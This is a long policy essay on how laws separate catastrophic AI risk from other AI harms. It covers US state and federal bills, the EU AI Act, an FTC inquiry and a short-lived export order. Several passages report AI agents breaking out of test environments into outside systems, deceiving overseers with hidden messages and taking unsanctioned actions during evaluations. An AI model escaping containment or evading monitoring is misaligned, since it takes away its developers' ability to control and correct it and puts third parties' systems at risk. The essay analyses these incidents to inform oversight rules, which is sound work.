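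The case for resilience can hold even if AI is not a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects would not make AI like earlier technologies, since even an unprecedented technology might spread slowly at first. But it accepts that they may be right about policy, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to slow down the defenders. Their essay also does not oppose AI regulation in general, since its argument, as a review in the legal journal Jotwell points out, does not extend to laws on AI's present harms, such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

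### Regulating uses rather than models

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, reach a similar preference through a legal argument. They compare AI built for a single task with general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Software that screens job applicants, borrowers or tenants always helps somebody make a decision about a person. It therefore raises the same concerns about discrimination, privacy and explanation each time, and one law can address them all.

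The dangers of a general-purpose model depend on its use. A children's story it writes may contain unsuitable content, a legal document may contain invented facts, and computer code may contain security holes. A rule for the model as a whole can only refer to what all these uses share, which is mostly technical features such as the model's size or the computation used to train it. Wang and colleagues say such rules tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

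Technical thresholds can cover too little or too much. A limit on computation may miss a program that spreads misinformation using little computation, yet restrict a harmless climate model. Companies can also change their methods to avoid a threshold. The EU's rules on genetically modified crops covered plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial advantages, and their risks may be as great or greater.

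General-purpose models are also harder to test. An evaluator can compare a hiring tool's predictions with known outcomes, but a general model behaves differently depending on its instructions, further training and the software around it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues criticise California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024 that would have made developers assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm.

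That criticism is strongest for harms that depend on the setting, such as bias in hiring, and weaker for dangerous skills. If a model writes a working attack on widely used software during a test, regulators learn something important regardless of who later uses the model. They learn much less from a failed attempt, because better instructions or further training might bring the skill out.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product, and a court would have to work out who introduced the fault. US courts are reluctant to hold the maker of a general tool liable for uses it could not foresee. Telephone manufacturers, for example, are not liable for crimes planned by telephone. Wang and colleagues still oppose exempting the large developers, which are few, control their models and have great power over everyone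 who builds on them.

### When a technology needs its own rules

Wang and colleagues allow rules based on technical properties if three conditions are met:

1. Rules that apply regardless of technology are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology or to how it is configured.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it does.

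Nuclear safety is their example of the first condition, because a meltdown does irreversible damage. For the second, they discuss sexual deepfakes of real people, which image generators produce so quickly and cheaply that removing them afterwards is hard. A government might therefore require image generators to have filters that block them. For the third, they give the argument that facial recognition is dangerous enough to ban outright.

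Two of these three examples involve present harms that are not catastrophes. The conditions can justify specific rules for a dangerous technology, but they don't distinguish AGI from everything else. Whether they are met also depends on the rule. A requirement to filter certain answers might meet them even if a licensing requirement for every large model did not.

#### Help with biological weapons

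Ordinary law covers the later steps of a biological attack fairly well. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can require suppliers to screen orders and laboratories to control access. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online. That comparison fails if a model can do what a search engine can't, such as correct a beginner's mistakes step by step. Wang and colleagues also suggest that AI could help design more lethal pathogens that evade current safeguards, or find ways to make a weapon from uncontrolled materials. Suppliers can refuse only what they recognise as dangerous, so rules that don't mention AI are weakest against new methods, and the first condition is partly met.

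The risk is indisputably severe, but how much of it to attribute to AI is less certain. The attempts that Anthropic disrupted do not settle this, because the people involved might have found the same help elsewhere. The most direct evidence would come from experiments comparing how far beginners get with and without a model.

The burden depends on how narrow the rule is. Requiring developers to block help with a short list of dangerous techniques would inconvenience some legitimate biologists, though developers could give verified laboratories fuller access. Requiring a licence for every model above a computation threshold would burden developers whose models pose no biological danger and miss small models trained specifically on biology. The three conditions therefore support a narrow duty to test and safeguard models, in addition to the screening of DNA orders, but not broad licensing on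 biological grounds alone.

#### Loss of control

Rules based on use apply less here because the break-ins happened before release. Criminal law doesn't easily cover the break-ins, since the main US law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic intended them. A victim could sue for negligence, but as with other extreme harms, a lawsuit may come too late or recover too little. The first condition is met more clearly here than for biological weapons.

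Attribution is also simpler, because no human attacker shares the blame and investigators traced much of the behaviour to how the companies had trained the models and set up the tests. It is harder to show that a catastrophe is plausible. The incidents show that models will break into outside systems to complete a task, but no one has shown that this leads to mass deaths, and Narayanan and Kapoor would still call the catastrophic version speculative. Wang and colleagues require only a plausible risk, not a proven one, and the break-ins probably meet that standard.

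A duty to isolate dangerous tests, keep records of what agents do and report escapes would impose costs on few companies and would be useful even if no catastrophe ever threatened. Halting the training of more capable models would require far stronger evidence. The containment duty could apply to anyone who tests an AI agent's hacking skills with its normal safeguards turned off, whatever the model's size, so it needn't depend on a computation threshold. Such a rule would regulate an activity, as Wang and colleagues prefer, but would still be specific to AI.

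### Tracing the steps that lead to harm

Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators look beyond the AI industry and map what they call the risk chain, the sequence of steps from an intention to the final harm. For a biological weapon, someone with a malicious or irresponsible intention forms an idea, turns it into data such as a pathogen's genome, and makes a living organism from the data. They must then grow, test and release the organism.

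The regulator first lists what makes each step difficult for a would-be attacker, such as a lack of scientific training, money or access to a suitable laboratory. Next, the regulator asks which existing laws depend on those difficulties. Controls on dangerous samples, for example, work only while an attacker needs the samples. Finally, the regulator asks how AI might remove a difficulty. AI could merge several steps into one, as when a model trained on biology replaces months of reading and experimental design. It could also identify a method that uses materials nobody controls, or make the work faster and cheaper.

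The results differ from law to law. If AI makes expert knowledge easy to obtain but people still need a laboratory to use it, controls on laboratories remain useful, while removing sensitive methods from published papers becomes much less useful. A legislature could fix the second policy without changing the first. The method's main strength is that it identifies where general law has stopped working, so legislators don't have to assume that AI has made all of it obsolete.

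The method was designed for a chain of events that starts with a human who wants something. For loss of control, the chain has to start elsewhere, perhaps with training that rewards shortcuts, and then follow the model out of its test environment and into other systems. Each step after the first has its own obstacles, such as a closed network connection, a password that opens only one system or an alert to security staff. Some obstacles have nothing to do with AI, such as the price of the phone number, which Mythos 5 could not afford.

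Two of the method's assumptions no longer hold. Laws often rely on fear of punishment, which has no obvious equivalent for an agent in a test. A regulator also has to list the possible routes in advance, but OpenAI's agents found communication channels that the company didn't know it had left open. A list of known routes is still useful, but it has to be backed by general limits, such as cutting off all outside connections and stopping a test when anything unexpected happens.

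The chains also differ in who controls the early steps. In biosecurity, a DNA supplier, a laboratory or an equipment seller may be able to stop an attack even if the AI developer fails to. In loss of control, every step before the escape happens on computers belonging to the developer or its contractors. Hospitals and power companies can still strengthen their defences, but only the developer can act before the model escapes. So when no human intends the harm, the method that Wang and colleagues offer as an alternative to a narrow focus on AI still leads to rules for AI developers.

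### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can investigate AI companies without a new law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry opened that summer. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. None of these demands is a finding that anyone broke the law.

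The legal basis is the FTC's power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company deceives consumers if it makes a misleading claim that matters to their decisions. If a developer had told customers that it kept dangerous tests isolated and the documents showed otherwise, the FTC might have a case. But a developer that had promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception, so enforcement against deception could encourage companies to say less about safety.

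A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Because the definition includes likely injury, the FTC can act before a disaster. It could argue that testing hacking agents behind weak barriers is unfair to the people whose data the agents might take. This argument would be new, and a court might doubt that a failed research test is a "practice" as Congress meant the word.

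The power to compel evidence is the most valuable part of the inquiry, since companies disclosed some of the incidents late or only after journalists had found them. The FTC is less well equipped to prevent the next incident. It cannot require every developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It often settles such cases with orders that last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments. Such a settlement could impose real supervision on Anthropic or OpenAI, but it would not bind a competitor the FTC had never investigated.

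### The export order of June 2026

The Commerce Department used general law much more forcefully. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Press reports said another US company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

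Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented and let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

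The Commerce Department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations allow the department to tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the second power against all foreigners.

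It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as exporting it. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's parameters or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. The Commerce Department itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have that power.

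Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that engineers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal a week later gave the court less reason to settle the point.

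General law allowed the government to act within a day, and a new agency could not have been much faster. But the order was poorly targeted, because it restricted who could use the models when the reported problem was that anyone might get past the safeguards. Even if Anthropic had been able to exclude foreigners, an American criminal could have kept using both models. The order also did not apply to other developers, whose models might have had the same weakness.

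The process had few of the checks a legislature would normally write into a licensing law. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The five senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in their letter of 3 August. They warned that customers who could lose an American model without notice might choose a Chinese one, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order.

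This intervention was extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own three tests, because it anticipated harm, burdened users who had done nothing wrong and bypassed normal lawmaking. Yet it came from existing statutes, not a special regime for AGI. A government that has only general powers may stretch them when it is alarmed, and the result can be harsher than a law written for the purpose. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead have published a control based on technical criteria, so that every developer knew which abilities would require a licence.

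The senators wanted Congress to pass a public framework for evaluating frontier models, and asked what notice a company would receive, what evidence it could offer and how it could appeal. Congress could write such protections into export law, which would make another order like the one of 12 June fairer and more predictable. But export law would still not cover an American model that escapes from a test and breaks into another American company, because such an incident need not involve a foreigner.

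## Can a law separate catastrophic AI risk from other AI harms?

A statute on catastrophic AI risk must define, in terms a court can apply, which models and companies it covers and how much harm counts as a catastrophe. California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, and the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill before Congress, would add most of that wording to federal law. The EU chose a broader definition and put it in a general AI statute.

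### Where the laws draw the line

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same figures.

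New York's law originally differed more from California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that lawmakers replaced a computation test for "large" developers with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July and went further than both states by requiring a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

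| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill of July 2026) | EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ creates a presumption |
| Company size for the main duties | Over $500 million revenue a year | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | No minimum |
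| Harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Same | Same | Same | No figure; large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; summarise risks from internal use | Same, plus registration | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit | Same as Illinois; the largest companies also need a licensed assessor | Test models, reduce systemic risks, keep models secure |
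| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Not enacted | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

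The Illinois fines and starting dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The fines differ far more than the definitions. A developer with a yearly turnover of $50 billion risks a fine of up to $1.5 billion in the EU, but only $1 million for a first violation in New York. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine could reach $365 million for a year-long violation. California and New York also require small companies that train frontier models to report on them and disclose serious incidents, but the penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

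None of the three state laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Each company sets its own risk thresholds and safeguards but must publish them, and the state can fine it for not following them. These duties are much milder than the licensing that OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023.

### Inside the FRONTIER Act

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a risk is catastrophic only if the harm could come about in one of three ways:

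1. A frontier model gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The state laws use the same list, except that they require "expert-level assistance" with a weapon and do not mention cyber weapons. A model that patiently corrects a beginner's mistakes might not be giving expert-level help, but that help may be unavailable from any public source, so the federal wording probably covers more of what makes a model dangerous.

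The bill has three tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Developers above the thresholds in the table must also publish a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow the framework. Companies with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months must also hire a licensed organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are good enough.

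The safeguards are good enough if a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is close to the expected-value rule, with no extra weight for very large disasters. Suppose an assessor valued a model's expected benefits at $200 billion and gave it a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $100 billion, so the model would pass. The Dutch limit for industrial accidents would not allow that risk.

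The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to give reasons, tell Congress within three days and defend the order at a hearing if the company asked for one. Officials followed no comparable procedure when they restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

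No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still act on other grounds, such as espionage, so those who wanted to avoid the hearing would have a reason to describe a danger as something other than a catastrophe.

### Which state rules would survive

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, having outsiders audit that work, and reporting incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, a guide to the bill from its sponsors, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause is meant to displace.

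States would keep their rules on how people use AI. They could enforce civil rights, privacy and consumer law against an employer that uses biased hiring software, and apply laws that do not single out AI developers. They could also protect children from harmful chatbots, so California could still adopt the audits and parental controls in SB 1119.

This division works only if each state rule clearly concerns either catastrophic risk or something else, and the clause on incident reporting makes that distinction unclear. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with catastrophic harm as only one example. If a state required chatbot companies to report adult suicides linked to their products, a company could argue that federal law bars the requirement, even though the bill would not make it report those deaths to anyone else. A court might reject the argument because the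 clause's heading refers to frontier AI, but Congress could avoid the dispute by limiting the clause to catastrophic incidents.

### A ban defined by human-level ability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI systems based on what they can do. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal regulator had rules in place.

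The best existing models probably meet the first part of this definition. They write, translate, program and solve mathematical problems better than most adults, and the definition requires only a broad range of tasks. A model with one serious weakness fails Hendrycks and colleagues' test for AGI, but it could still be a "superintelligence" under this bill.

A developer would reply that "human" performance means the performance of the best specialists, or that a model does not match people if it cannot learn on the job. The summary does not settle either point. If Sanders and Casar want to ban only future systems, they need wording closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Under the present wording, prosecutors could argue that the ban covers products already on sale, and the summary provides for the supervised destruction of any superintelligence.

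The part about disempowering humanity has the opposite problem. No existing model is known to have that ability, and regulators could not safely test for it by letting a model try.

### Four cases

#### An engineered pandemic

The US definitions cover a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help. It would probably kill far more than 50 people, the release would be a single incident, and biological weapons are on the list. But a small model trained only on biology would fall outside all four US texts, because it uses too little computation and is not general-purpose. All four also exclude information publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form. If an attacker used several models, it might also be hard to show that any one of them contributed materially.

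#### A model that escapes from a test

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. New York's law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted version of SB 315, have the same condition. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute whether its agents' hidden messages met that standard.

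SB 53 applies to this case indirectly. A large developer's safety framework must cover models that get around oversight during internal use, and California can fine a company that ignores its own framework.

The FRONTIER Act would require a report on any loss of control, even if no one is injured. The 72-hour reporting period begins once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The bill might have required OpenAI to report in late May, when one of its teams noticed the first signs, about seven weeks before the company investigated. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and Anthropic could argue that its models evaded nothing, because the company had left the internet connection open by mistake.

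Such incidents are not rare in testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 report in which the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs. A law that requires reports only after an injury would leave out most of the near misses that regulators could learn from.

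#### A chatbot linked to many suicides

Suppose that over three years, 60 people killed themselves after separate conversations with the same chatbot, and courts found that it had contributed to every death. The total would exceed the 50-death threshold in the US definitions, but that threshold applies to a single incident, and each death would be a separate one. Even if all the deaths happened on the same day, they would probably not count, because the definitions don't list encouraging suicide as qualifying conduct.

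In the EU, a single death can be a "serious incident", and systemic risk includes public health effects that spread because a model has so many users. The EU Act could therefore cover this case if the chatbot's underlying model is in the systemic-risk tier. But Schwab and colleagues, citing a comparison of SB 53 with the EU Act, say that neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report.

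If a catastrophe law leaves out the suicides, families can still sue for negligence, and states can still regulate chatbots directly. The exclusion is a problem mainly if legislators pass the catastrophe law and then treat AI regulation as finished.

#### Gradual loss of democratic control

Suppose a few companies or officials gain so much power through AI that elections no longer change who is in charge. If this happens gradually, without deaths or property damage, none of the US definitions would apply at any stage. They also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, which might itself be concentrating power.

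The statutes cover only deaths, injuries and property damage. They leave out the centralisation of power, which is a significant omission because Saeri and colleagues' panel thought it almost as likely to end in catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks.

The Sanders-Casar definition mentions overthrowing or undermining the US government only as something an AI system might be able to plan and carry out itself, so it would not clearly cover people who use AI for that purpose. The EU's definition comes closest because it extends to harm to "society as a whole", but the Commission would still have to trace a slow political change to the abilities of a particular model.

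### Risks that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a more general account of what single-incident definitions leave out. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence seizes the resources it needs for some goal and destroys humanity in the process. An accumulative catastrophe builds from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

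Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and tailored propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts, and constant surveillance has made them afraid to speak. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Attackers can strike from networks of insecure household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

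Under SB 53, the attack on the grids could count as a catastrophe if a frontier model carried it out without human oversight, but the years of propaganda, surveillance and unemployment that turned a severe blackout into a collapse would not. A company could therefore comply with the law while contributing to all three.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a regional crisis can become global. The pandemic supports the claim that shocks spread, but not that their damage is permanent, since most economies recovered. The scenario is a thought experiment with no estimate of its likelihood. It shows that an accumulative catastrophe is conceivable, but the evidence for misuse or for models escaping their tests is much stronger.

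Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is this complex, so regulators should watch for signs that society is becoming fragile. However, the paper leaves open what those signs are and where the dangerous thresholds lie.

Kasirzadeh still supports special rules for advanced AI. She proposes central oversight for decisive risks, including international monitoring of AI development, and a network of bodies for accumulative risks, each watching one sector and sharing what it finds. But she argues against keeping the two kinds of oversight apart, because if one regulator looks only for disasters and others only for bias, fraud or unemployment, nobody may notice how these problems make each other worse.

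### The case for a narrow law

The best reply is that narrow laws are easier to enforce. To fine a company, a prosecutor has to show what it did, when it did it and which duty it broke. A court can check for "more than 50 deaths in a single incident" but not for "weakening society's resilience." A vague duty would also give officials wide discretion over companies that build tools for writing and argument, which is dangerous if the worry is that governments will abuse their power.

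When California officials review SB 53's definitions each year, they must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Besides clear definitions, a law needs a way to find violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits partly address this problem, since an outside firm will look at a developer's internal records every year. But the auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, and those requirements let the company choose its own risk thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would also judge whether the safeguards are adequate, though only at the few largest companies.

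The argument for enforceability also doesn't require the single-incident rule. A legislature could make companies report once courts or coroners had linked more than a set number of deaths to the same model within a year. That rule would cover the 60 suicides and would still only require counting deaths. It would not cover the loss of democratic control, but competition law, election law and limits on government surveillance are probably better tools for that than any definition of a dangerous model.

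### Does 10²⁶ identify the frontier?

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that call the computation threshold into question. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high.

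Those Claude models are therefore not frontier models under the US statutes. Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report on them or cover them in its safety framework, and if one of them escaped, California would only encourage Anthropic to report the incident. The company may still disclose all this voluntarily, but the statutes were meant to replace voluntary disclosure.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, so the problem is likely to get worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025, an equally capable one would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ in 2027. The newer model would be just as dangerous but fall outside the American definitions, and a year later its equivalent would fall below the EU's threshold as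 well.

The FRONTIER Act would make this harder to correct. It would let officials raise the computation threshold but not lower it, even though they would have to consider algorithmic progress, which is usually a reason to lower the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. The department has to follow a federal definition if one exists and suits SB 53's purposes, so a federal threshold that could only rise might keep California from lowering its own.

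Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would cover a larger number of capable models, but also more models that pose little danger. A threshold based on tested abilities would match the risk more closely, but a company would not know whether the law applied until it had trained the model. The company might also have a reason to test less thoroughly.

Regulating the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, may be a better remedy. One provision of SB 53 already does this by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever the model's size. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained, or started to train, at least one model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so the provision doesn't cover companies that have always stayed below that line. Congress could close the gap by using the FRONTIER Act's spending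 thresholds on their own. Any company that spent $1 billion on AI development in three years would then have to meet the duties for all its most capable models.

### Two tiers in one EU statute

The EU's AI Act covers catastrophic risk as well as hiring software and undressing tools. Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU have basic duties such as documenting the models, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data, though open-weight models are exempt from some of these. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

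Under the EU's computation threshold, unlike the American one, training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also put a smaller model in the upper tier because of its abilities or its number of users. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in California. The EU's approach is easier to adapt to algorithmic progress, but it gives officials more discretion and companies less certainty.

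Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The break-ins may be the first major test of that power. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

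The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which has little to do with how the Act separates catastrophic risk from other harms. Some lawyers argue that, because of this exemption, the Act does not cover the break-ins. The exemption would fit Anthropic's internal research model better than a model customers were already using. If the lawyers are right, the EU's broad definition of systemic risk does not apply at the stage when these incidents happened. The American texts define catastrophe more narrowly but expressly cover internal use.

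### What twenty other jurisdictions have done

Few other governments have tried to draw such a line in binding law. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions where no company builds frontier models. They looked for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous conduct, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded missing rules as carefully as existing ones, using data up to 30 July 2026.

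Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the study had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and the most precise definitions tended to appear in non-binding guidance and strategy papers. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern what a person does with AI as what a system can do. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to evaluate their models.

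Four-fifths of the bodies responsible had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Most of these governments therefore regulate uses through existing institutions, as Wang and colleagues prefer. They may do so more out of necessity than preference, because the models they have to deal with are built abroad by companies they cannot license or tax. Hospitals, banks and online platforms are easier for them to regulate than developers. Schwab and colleagues counted provisions but did not measure their effects, so the survey cannot show whether countries with separate rules are safer.

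Kaplan's statement also creates a difficulty for the survey by Schwab and colleagues, which used SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold, with outside estimates of training computation, to decide which countries host a frontier developer. France and Canada qualified for the study because the models of Mistral AI and Cohere fell below the threshold, but by Kaplan's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 did too.

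## Does attention to catastrophe come at the expense of present harms?

Many critics of separate governance, including Mueller, think that fear of AGI draws effort away from the harms AI already causes. If they are right, a law on frontier models makes a law on hiring software or chatbots less likely. Warnings about catastrophe could shift public concern, media coverage, money and talent, or regulators' mandates away from present harms. Each of these effects needs separate evidence, since a newspaper reader can worry about two dangers at once but a regulator with forty staff has to choose what to work on.

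### The argument from distraction

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) gives a formal version of the critics' complaint that talk of existential risk leaves less effort for problems such as bias and misinformation. They say it does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, helping companies steer debate towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.

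Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of existential risk caused any of the effects critics attribute to it. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment in AI. Executives already had influence, and those in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually used it to downplay risks. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk but signed several on deepfakes, the opposite of what the critics would predict. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper is not neutral, but its examples are easy to check.

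The paper is less convincing when it discusses proposals to regulate AI companies only once their models reach certain future capabilities. It accepts that somebody could propose this in theory, but finds that political leaders have not. OpenAI's founders proposed something close to this in 2023, when they asked for strict oversight above a capability threshold and no licences or audits below it. No legislature adopted the plan, but it shows that a company can use catastrophic risk to argue for light rules on its present products.

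Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. A person worried about discrimination may want developers to remove biased and toxic text from training data, a step that someone worried about an AI takeover might consider useless.

### What frightening headlines do to public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

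Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the results.

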